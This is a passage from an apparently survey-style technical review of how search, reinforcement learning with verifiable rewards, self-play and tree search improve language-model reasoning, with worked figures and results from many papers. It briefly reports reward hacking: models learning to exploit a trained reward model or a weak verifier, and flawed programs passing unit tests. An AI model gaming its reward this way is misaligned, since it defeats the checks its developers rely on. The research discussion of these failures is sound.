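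Many proposed steps will express the same idea in different words. Suppose 90% of the policy's probability goes to paraphrases of one approach and 10% to a different one. Eight samples will then miss the second approach 43% of the time. A rule such as PUCT would treat the paraphrases as separate moves and use visits on each. Yao and colleagues reduced the repetition by asking for several short proposals in one response, so that the model had its earlier proposals in context when it generated the next.

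Merging similar branches afterwards can end a search too early. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila and Maurya, 2026) tested merging with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500. A method that merged branches with similar meanings reached candidate solutions efficiently, but it permanently discarded unexplored paths, so it could run out of branches to extend and stop improving with budget still unspent. A chess program can safely merge two branches that reach exactly the same position, but a method that merges half-written arguments has to predict whether a difference in wording will matter later.

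Judging a partial argument is harder still. Schultz and colleagues used Stockfish to label millions of chess positions, and Snell and colleagues trained their process reward model on mathematics questions with known answers. Most conversations have no comparable source of labels, and Schultz and colleagues say that designing a good value function for them is an open problem.

### What happens when the search ends

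A system with fixed weights must repeat the search on every new problem. The DeepSeek model that solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts would still solve about 16% of similar problems with one. Snell and colleagues hoped to train the model on the results of its search, much as expert iteration does in games, but left this for future work. The internal search of Schultz and colleagues doesn't show whether a model can improve this way, because the search trees used in training contained evaluations from game engines, not the model's own discoveries.

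High coverage makes such training possible in principle. If a model is right once in a thousand samples, it could learn from that sample, provided a verifier can find it. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a weak verifier would also let wrong answers into the training data, and that the trained model might learn to exploit the verifier instead of solving the task.

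## Reinforcement learning on checkable problems: better guesses or better use of old ones?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, makes a model more likely to produce the chains of reasoning that led it to correct answers. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known numerical answer or programming tasks with unit tests. As in the previous section, the first guess is the single-sample answer.

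### The training loop

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample a group of $G$ chains for the same question from the current policy.
2. Check each final answer and give the chain a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group to get the chain's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
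4. Change the weights so that tokens in chains with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in the others less probable.

Suppose 4 of 16 chains are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right chain has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

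The update maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of chain $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the update gains nothing by making a good chain more than 1.2 times as probable, which keeps each change small. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model.

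An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate value model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a partial chain will turn out. GRPO does without this model and uses the group's average reward instead. But it gives every token in a chain the same advantage, including the false starts in a chain that ended well. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, supplied a separate target for every move.

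If all the chains in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. The version of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups. A policy that solves a question 5% of the time has about a 56% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. That chance falls to 8% for a policy that solves it 0.5% of the time, and to 0.16% for one that solves it 0.01% of the time. Self-play in Go doesn't have this problem because one side wins every game, so even a network that plays at random has wins to learn from.

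### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run used no human-written solutions. It also used no trained reward model, because DeepSeek had found that the model being trained learns to exploit one during large-scale training. Simple rules checked the answers and rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer. At each training step, the model generated 16 chains of reasoning for each of 32 questions, which came to about 5.3 million chains over 10,400 steps. Repeated sampling was the only search in the loop, and DeepSeek tried tree search without success.

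On the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over 16 samples raised the final model's accuracy to 86.7%, so search still added nearly nine points even after the first guess had become much better. During training, the average response grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches within a chain, though nobody had given it examples of either.

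The base model may have seen examples, though. DeepSeek trained it on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and the text included a lot of mathematics and code. The researchers say this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and improve. So the rise in pass@1 could mean that R1-Zero learned to solve new problems, or that it learned to produce on its first try solutions that the base model already produced occasionally.

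### The crossover at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these possibilities apart by comparing trained models with their base models at many values of $k$. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but as $k$ grew the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce.

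A trained model can solve more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many. In a hypothetical example, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
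| 5 | 23% | 60% |
| 17 | 58% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 18 samples, but the trained model's first guess is far better, even if it has learned no new solutions. It produces in one attempt solutions that the base model needed dozens of attempts to find reliably, much as the Hex apprentice learned to play immediately the moves its expert had found by search. The dispute is about whether RLVR also lets search find solutions it could not find before.

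Yue and colleagues followed one GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on new problems and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on those problems by only 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points, while accuracy on the training problems kept climbing. Much of the later loss of coverage therefore looks like overfitting. Of the six algorithms the researchers compared, Reinforce++ slightly raised pass@256 on the new problems, to 69.7%, and three others came within a point of the base model. A short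 run therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, although none of the algorithms increased it by much.

Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that its base could solve, and solved one that its base could not.

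Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens in a text. The trained model's chains had low perplexity under the base model, and they took this as evidence that the base model could have written them. But they used chains for only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a single decisive token that the base model would rarely produce. If a model gives 90% probability to every token of a 1,000-token chain, the perplexity is 1.11. If it gives one crucial token a probability of 0.01% instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.12, but the model will almost never produce that token. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) argues that the gain from training does consist of a few decisions that the base model would not make.

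By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning chains of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every value of $k$ tested. A model of this size can therefore produce a wider range of solutions than its base does, so the limit in the RLVR experiments probably came from too little exploration rather than from the size of the network.

### Whether success at large k is a fair measure

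The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model's wrong answers are not random, but some of a base model's success at large $k$ must come from luck.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of reasoning behind right answers on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid chain for 24. On the AIME, after they had removed the easily guessed problems, the base model had a valid chain for five of the six problems whose reasoning they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole crossover, but the AIME sample is tiny.

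Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each chain several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. The 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 samples. Its lead was larger on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

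The trained model showed little advantage on two easier tests, which the base model could already solve within a few tries, and none on Minerva. The judge could also have distorted the comparison. At 1,024 samples, a judge that sometimes accepts bad reasoning will credit the base model with problems it solved by luck, which makes the trained model's lead look too small. A judge that sometimes rejects good reasoning can make the lead look too large, because a base model with one valid chain in a thousand loses the problem if that chain is rejected, while a trained model with hundreds of valid chains does not. Wen and colleagues used strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts to limit both errors.

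Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, even though it rewards only final answers. Suppose 20% of chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average advantage is then 1.46 for a sound chain and −0.36 for an unsound one. The proof assumes only that sound chains reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, and that the group of sampled chains is large and includes both right and wrong answers. But 31% of the right answers in this example come from unsound chains, and GRPO rewards these as much as the sound ones. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, many right answers to the easier training questions still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps. The theorem also doesn't show how GRPO could learn a sound chain that the policy never samples.

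Lucky numerical guesses can't explain the crossover in programming, because a random guess almost never passes a set of unit tests, though Stroebl and colleagues showed that some flawed programs pass. The results for code are also mixed, since Wen and colleagues cite other researchers who found that training improved pass@k on recent programming problems even at large $k$.

Failure at large $k$ is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1% per sample. Pass@256 assumes a perfect verifier, so it suits a program that searches for formal proofs. It also gives a rough idea of how much material is available for further training, but it overstates the ability of a model that has to answer once.

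### Problems gained and lost

A second reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. Liu and colleagues argued this in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained for many more steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically reset the reference model, so that the penalty for moving away from it wouldn't keep the policy close to its starting point. They suggested that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and ended before real exploration could begin.

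According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL brought lasting gains in coverage on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those in training, while coverage on others plateaued. Wen and colleagues add that Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss of pass@k. Like ProRL, R1-Zero's run was long (10,400 steps) and periodically replaced the reference model (every 400 steps). The 450-step run in the table above is so much shorter that it is poor evidence about what such training can do.

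The same survey reports that, in theory, standard training cannot produce an output to which the base model gives zero probability. By itself, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. In practice, training depends on whether any of the samples succeeds.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through ordinary training. Some problems that the model initially failed in all 256 samples became solvable, but as training continued, a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite the gains. Chance alone would move some problems in each direction, since a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem solves it within 256 samples only about half the time. A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers restricted training updates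 to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

Ordinary training does little for these problems because most of its updates go to problems the model can already solve. Raising a problem's success rate from 50% to 90% adds 40 points to its pass@1 and almost nothing to its pass@256. Raising another problem's rate from 0.5% to 0.6% adds only 0.1 points to its pass@1 but six points to its pass@256.

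Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, likewise traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Correct solutions to these problems are too scarce to appear reliably in the training groups, so the model can lose them as training on other problems changes the policy. Zhou keeps the policy close to the base model on the rarely solved problems and trains normally on the rest. On Omni-MATH, over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

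*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the opposite view. It models training as shifting probability among strategies that the policy shares across all problems. Suppose algebra solves 80% of problems, checking cases solves the other 20%, and the base model picks each method half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its coverage approaches 100%. If training makes it always choose algebra, pass@1 rises to 80%, but coverage also falls to 80%. The paper proves that when strategies specialise like this, any update that raises pass@1 must make some problem less likely to be solved. A policy that learned which method suits which problem could avoid the trade-off, so the theorem applies only to the extent that real training fails to teach this.

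Developers can also shift the balance by changing the reward. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trained Gemma2-9B to succeed at least once in eight samples. On the MATH test, its pass@16 was 48.4%, compared with 42.6% when each sample was rewarded separately, while its pass@1 was 20.7%, compared with 22.2%. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from rewarding each sample separately.

Two other papers show that the question remains unsettled. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 samples, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The developers took this as a reason to cancel a longer run. However, a difference of one problem in 30 could easily be due to chance, and the developers acknowledge that they had not tried ProRL's recipe. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings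 to primacy bias, an excessive influence of early training on what a model learns later, but its experiments don't cover programming.

RLVR can let a model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but with ordinary training recipes the model usually loses the ability to solve at least as many others. In the controlled runs, these losses are small compared with the gains in pass@1, and they depend on choices a developer can change.

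### Sharpening

RLVR uses information from outside the model, because somebody supplies the answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model could gain without outside feedback. The model can't create information it doesn't have, but it may have knowledge that is hard to extract. Finding the most probable complete response can be computationally intractable, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A model can therefore score its own samples by their probability and train on the best, which the paper calls sharpening.

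In their reinforcement learning version, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+1/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ sharpens more. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. With $\beta = 0.1$, these become 81%, 19% and 0.5%. Once one response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding is certain to produce it, and no search is necessary.

Like a majority vote, sharpening helps only if the most probable response is right. If that response is wrong, RLVR would make it less probable, because it doesn't match the answer key. This is a reason not to equate RLVR with sharpening, although critics often say that RLVR "only sharpens".

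Sharpening also requires the base model to produce the best response often enough for training to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this by averaging $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*)$ over the questions, where $y^*$ is the most probable response. If that response has a 10% probability on half the questions and 0.1% on the rest, the average is 505, and the hard half accounts for nearly all of it. They prove that for any method that only samples from the base model and scores the results, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to this average. Deliberate exploration, which seeks out unusual responses, can reduce the number of samples when the problem has suitable structure.

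In experiments with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding. Training on responses chosen this way then improved single answers in some of these cases. Huang and colleagues note that this training teaches a model to do in one answer what had taken a parallel search over many samples, and that other work suggests a long serial computation can't be replaced in the same way. This may partly explain why the model trained on written-out searches for cryptarithms learned so little.

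### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge its answers by reading them, as a teacher marks homework. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement in average accuracy when a model filters its answers by its own judgement:

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{filtered answers}) - J(\text{all answers}),$$

where $J$ is the accuracy. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 57% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 17 points. If it accepted 60% of each kind, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would give it nothing to learn.

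A model can improve by training on its own filtered answers only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, its answers vary in quality, and training reproduces the filtered answers faithfully. People often summarise this less exactly, saying that a model can improve itself only where it judges answers better than it produces them. The guaranteed gain is the accuracy added by filtering minus whatever accuracy the training step loses.

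Song and colleagues measured the gap with 128 answers per question on GSM8K and MATH. For small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, nearly every self-checking method gave a gap of zero or less, even though the models solved some of the problems. With some methods, such as asking for a written justification and a score, the share of remaining errors that filtering removed grew steadily with the base model's training compute. Repeated self-training closed the gap within a few rounds, and the answers became less varied.

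With an answer key or proof checker, the model doesn't have to judge its own answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can therefore continue after self-training has stalled, as long as the model's sampled answers to a problem include both right and wrong ones.

### Better reasoning or longer chains

A better single-sample answer can come from better steps or from more of them. R1-Zero's results combine the two. The clearest sign that length mattered came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on each chain from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some of that jump may have come from chains that the old limit would have cut off before they reached an answer. Wen and colleagues suggest that GRPO lengthens chains because long ones are right more often on average, so it rewards length along with whatever else those chains contain.

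In a GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on 500 MATH questions rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in 150 steps, while pass@256 barely moved from 96.2%. They can't tell whether the improvement in single-sample answers came from longer chains. The base and trained models had the same limit of 16,384 tokens, but their chains could still differ in length. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting, since base models often format their answers badly.

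Wen and colleagues offer better evidence that the reasoning itself improved, because the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps of training, though they didn't hold length constant either. Song and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens, so their gap can't come from very long chains, but it measures how much a model could learn from filtering, not how much it learned in training.

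Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may not require training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that starting a base model's response with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the benefit. The cue contains no mathematics, so that part of the benefit must come from reasoning that the base model could already do but seldom began. Comparing the base and trained models at equal reasoning chain lengths would show how much of the rest comes from longer chains.

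## Self-play and tree search as teachers of language models

GRPO learns from whole chains sampled from the policy. AlphaZero's network instead learned from a search that chose better moves than the network did, against an opponent that got stronger as the network improved. In their survey of tree search and reward design, Wei and colleagues point out that MCTS in games plans against an opponent's replies, while the version used with language models has no opponent. A mathematics problem also doesn't get harder as the solver improves. To reproduce AlphaZero's loop in language, a developer needs a search that improves on the policy's first guess (again, its single-sample answer), a way to check what the search finds, and a supply of new problems at the right difficulty.

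### Training on one's own checked solutions

The simplest version of the loop needs no tree. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in the right answer.
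3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a new chain. The program keeps the chain if it reaches that answer, and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the chains kept, and the tuned model writes the chains for the next round.

They tested it on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and on GSM8K.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
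|---|---|---|
| Prompted, one chain of thought | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give immediate answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger than the model trained with STaR, fine-tuned to answer immediately, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. Some of STaR's advantage came from including worked examples in the training text. When the researchers left them out, STaR without hints scored 60.9%, hardly better than the smaller model trained to answer immediately.

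The loop stalls because questions the model never solves add nothing to its training. After 36 rounds on GSM8K without hints, the model was training on only 25% of the questions. Hints were meant to fix this. They raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32% in one round, but barely helped on GSM8K. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the loop couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

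Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more varied samples to solve the remaining questions made the trained models worse, because more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Avoiding this harm would require a stricter check than comparing final answers with an answer key, which doesn't detect bad reasoning and lets a random guess on a five-option question pass one time in five.

### Why tree search worked for rStar-Math and not for DeepSeek

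Mathematics allows a stricter check. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei et al.) describes several systems that use MCTS to label the steps of a solution, or that train value models from final answers alone, so that nobody has to mark each step by hand.

rStar-Math, by Guan and colleagues, went furthest in copying AlphaZero. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), its policy is a small language model that writes every step twice, as an explanation in words and as Python code. The system runs the code to check the step, and MCTS explores alternative steps. The search results then train both the policy and a process reward model, and the improved pair runs the next search. After four rounds on 747,000 problems, which produced millions of solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH and solved 53.3% of the problems on the AIME.

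These scores come from a system that still searches when it answers, so they don't show how good the first guess had become. The first round also used solutions from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a much larger and stronger model, so part of the gain came from distillation. The rest came from a combination of tree search, code checks and a great deal of new data, and the headline scores don't show how much each contributed.

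DeepSeek's report on R1, published the same month, lists MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers had the language model mark off its reasoning steps, searched over them using a trained value model, and then trained both models on the results. They gave two reasons for giving up. First, a chain of thought has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when they limited how many the search could try at each point, it got stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guides every step, but they found it hard to train one accurate enough, so the language model didn't keep improving from round to round. They said MCTS could still improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand.

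The two results are compatible. rStar-Math worked only on mathematics, where running the code removes many bad branches before the reward model scores them. This check is partial, since code that runs can still carry out the wrong plan, but DeepSeek's search had no similar check. DeepSeek's GRPO run was also already raising accuracy with plain sampling, so tree search was worth adding only if its gains justified a much more complicated system. A small model that starts from a stronger model's solutions, as in rStar-Math, has more to gain from tree search.

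### Models that set their own tasks

STaR and rStar-Math both use a fixed set of questions. In 2025, three projects tried to remove that limit.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model play two roles. As proposer, it writes a small Python program and turns it into a puzzle, such as predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructing the program from examples. As solver, it tries the puzzle, and Python checks the answer. The solver earns 1 for a right answer. If the solver's average success rate on a puzzle is $\bar{r}$, the proposer earns

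$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1,\\ 1-\bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.9 for a puzzle that the solver gets right 10% of the time, and no reward for an impossible one. Training without human-written puzzles raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter base model and by 15.2 points for one specialised in code. When the researchers stopped training the proposer, the overall score fell by only about 1.4 points, so most of the gain came from practising on checked programs rather than from learning to set better ones.

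*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics questions in ordinary language, whose answers Python can't check. A challenger model writes the questions, and a solver model answers each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct, and the solver earns a reward for matching it. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the solver's answers match, the challenger earns $1 - 2|\hat{p}-\tfrac12|$, less a penalty for repeating similar questions. Before the penalty, the challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the most common one.

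Three rounds of self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores on mathematics tests by about 6.5 points, but the share of answer keys that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The keys got worse because the design rewards the challenger most for questions on which the solver is least sure, and the majority vote that sets the keys is least reliable on those questions. Further rounds would train the solver on a growing share of wrong answers.

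*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using games, whose rules determine the winner. The model plays both sides of two-player games, such as a simple three-card poker, and learns from winning and losing. It needs no proposer, because the opponent supplies the difficulty. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the poker game alone gave a reported 8.6% improvement in mathematics, more than fine-tuning it on 25,000 games by expert players. Because one side of a game often has an advantage, the researchers subtracted the average result for each side. Without this correction, training could collapse, with the model gradually ceasing to write out its reasoning.

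None of the three used tree search, so their gains must come from checked practice, extra data, or drawing out abilities the base model already had. The last explanation is hard to rule out for Qwen3 base models, because Wang and colleagues recovered much of the benefit of reinforcement learning with a short cue.

### Board-game searches written out as text

A model that generates its own training data passes on its mistakes. To avoid this, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used separate expert networks in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained these MuZero-style networks by self-play on four small board games (Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and a mixture of noughts and crosses with chess), then converted the networks' searches into text for training language models.

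The expert ran 50 simulations at each position. A program recorded the chosen move, the most-visited alternative and, where available, one likely reply by the opponent. It replayed these moves in the game and discarded anything that didn't match. It then described in words what the replay showed, leaving out the search's numerical values. The finished set had about 15,600 examples. Four fifths were prompts to choose a move, and the rest were questions about the position, such as which moves were legal.

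Molfetta and colleagues call this data superhuman because of what earlier self-play programs achieved. Their own experts were small networks with modest searches, so those earlier results don't establish how well these experts would play against strong humans.

The main training method is on-policy self-distillation. The student model sees only the rules, the position and the legal moves, and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the model, with the expert's explanation added to its prompt, processes that answer and gives a probability for each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. The student therefore gets guidance on its own text, including its mistakes.

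After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training data contained no mathematics. Its win rate across 15 games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%.

As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the training with a simple rule-following player in place of the search experts. This player's explanations were short and did not compare moves.

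| Model | Maths: before | Rule-based | Search | Wins: before | Rule-based | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the rule-based player produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics, or 78%. Search accounted for at most 2.7 points. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers used a single random seed, and lowering the learning rate in a separate set of runs on the same model changed the mathematics average by 2.6 points. For the other models, the search experts and the rule-based player differed by less than half a point in mathematics.

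Much of the 9.8-point gain probably comes from learning how to present an answer. In both kinds of training, the model learned to reason briefly and put its final answer in a box, and the mathematics tests also asked for a boxed answer. A base model has the most to gain from such practice, and the base model was the only one that improved by more than a few points. The explanations also contain little that could carry over to algebra. One published example consists only of the claims that column 4 is better than column 7 and that the opponent's reply in column 1 doesn't end the game. Training the model in the same way on random legal moves would show how much of the gain depends on good play.

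The evidence that search helped is stronger in the games. The search experts led the rule-based player by 7 to 10 points on all three Qwen models, though not on Llama. But Molfetta and colleagues also report an average score that counts a draw as half a win, and for Qwen3-4B-Base it is 39.9%, lower than the 45% win rate. That is impossible if both figures average the same games in the same way, so the size of the gain is less certain.

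Plain fine-tuning on the experts' explanations did worse. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to 30.3 but cut its share of legal moves from 65% to 35%. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, that share fell from 100% to 31%. A more varied mixture of five games and 45 altered versions of them raised the mathematics average to 39.2 with the same number of training steps.

This experiment distills AlphaZero-style systems into a language model. The experts finish learning before the language model starts, so there is no loop of search and training in language through which the model could improve its own teacher.

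### Tree search inside reinforcement learning

The most direct test of search as a teacher is to add it to reinforcement learning, keep the number of samples the same, then measure the trained model without search. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) did this with four Qwen3 models.

The method builds on PPO and uses its value model. It first samples ordinary chains of thought, then finds the point in the best chain so far where a new continuation is expected to improve most on the existing one. The current policy writes new endings from that point. A rare correct solution may need a good opening that the policy seldom writes, so the method tries several endings when it finds a promising one.

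Branching also distorts the training data. If three endings share one opening, a simple average counts the endings together three times as heavily as the opening. Giving each ending a third of the weight corrects this. In a test with 15 extra endings, the error in the average training update rose from 0.13 to 0.49 without the correction and stayed at about 0.13 with it. Some bias remains, because where the method branches depends on how earlier attempts turned out.

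Every method had 4,096 samples per update for 400 updates. The results cover 902 problems from six mathematics tests.

| Model | pass@1, PPO | pass@1, with tree search | pass@32, PPO | pass@32, with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.1% | 50.9% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9% | 61.2% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.1% | 64.4% | 76.6% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 81.3% |

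Training with tree search gave a better first guess than PPO in all four models, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Both methods used the same kind of answer checks and had to learn the same answer format, so these gains are better evidence for search than the larger ones in the board-game experiment. They are still small, and the smallest gain in pass@32 is four problems out of 902. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no tree, had a slightly higher pass@1 than the tree-search method on Qwen3-8B. Because the comparison is with PPO, the higher pass@32 doesn't show that the models could solve problems their starting versions couldn't.

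Lu and colleagues also measured how much tree search improves a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers. With 128 samples per problem, search guided by the answer key found at least one right answer for 82.6% of problems, compared with 80.8% for independent samples. When the learned value model guided the search instead, a majority vote was right on 67.9% of problems, compared with 66.9% for independent samples. This supports DeepSeek's view that the value model is the weak point, though even using the answer key added less than two points.

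The gains over PPO were larger in simulated robot control, where a program computes the reward exactly. Branching at random improved on PPO by an average of 5.3% over five tasks, and choosing where to branch raised the average gain only to 8.0%. The full method reached 18.7% by also giving earlier actions credit for the best continuation found after them, instead of the average of those continuations. The same method without the correction for branching reached 11.5%.

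### Learning during a single problem

All these methods train a model first and test it later. *Policy of Thoughts* (Jiao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the policy while solving a single problem, then discards the update.

The model writes three candidate programs at a time within a tree search, up to 60 in all. Each program's reward is the fraction of the available unit tests it passes. If no program passes every test, GRPO adjusts a small add-on to the model's weights and the search continues with the updated policy. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, but with partial credit, three programs that pass 0, 2 and 4 of ten tests have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the policy can move towards the best of them. A separate set of hidden tests determines whether the final program counts as correct.

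On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, the researchers ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without each part.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 27.4% |
| Best of 20 attempts | 37.7% |
| Tree search, fixed policy | 37.1% |
| Tree search, policy updated during the problem | 49.7% |

With a fixed policy, tree search did no better than 20 separate attempts. The further 12.6 points came from learning between attempts. The paper estimates that, on the previous version of the test, the full method used only about 28% more computation than best-of-20, and less than the other tree searches. The size of the gain needs confirming, because another table in the paper gives about 57% for the same method on what is labeled the same test.

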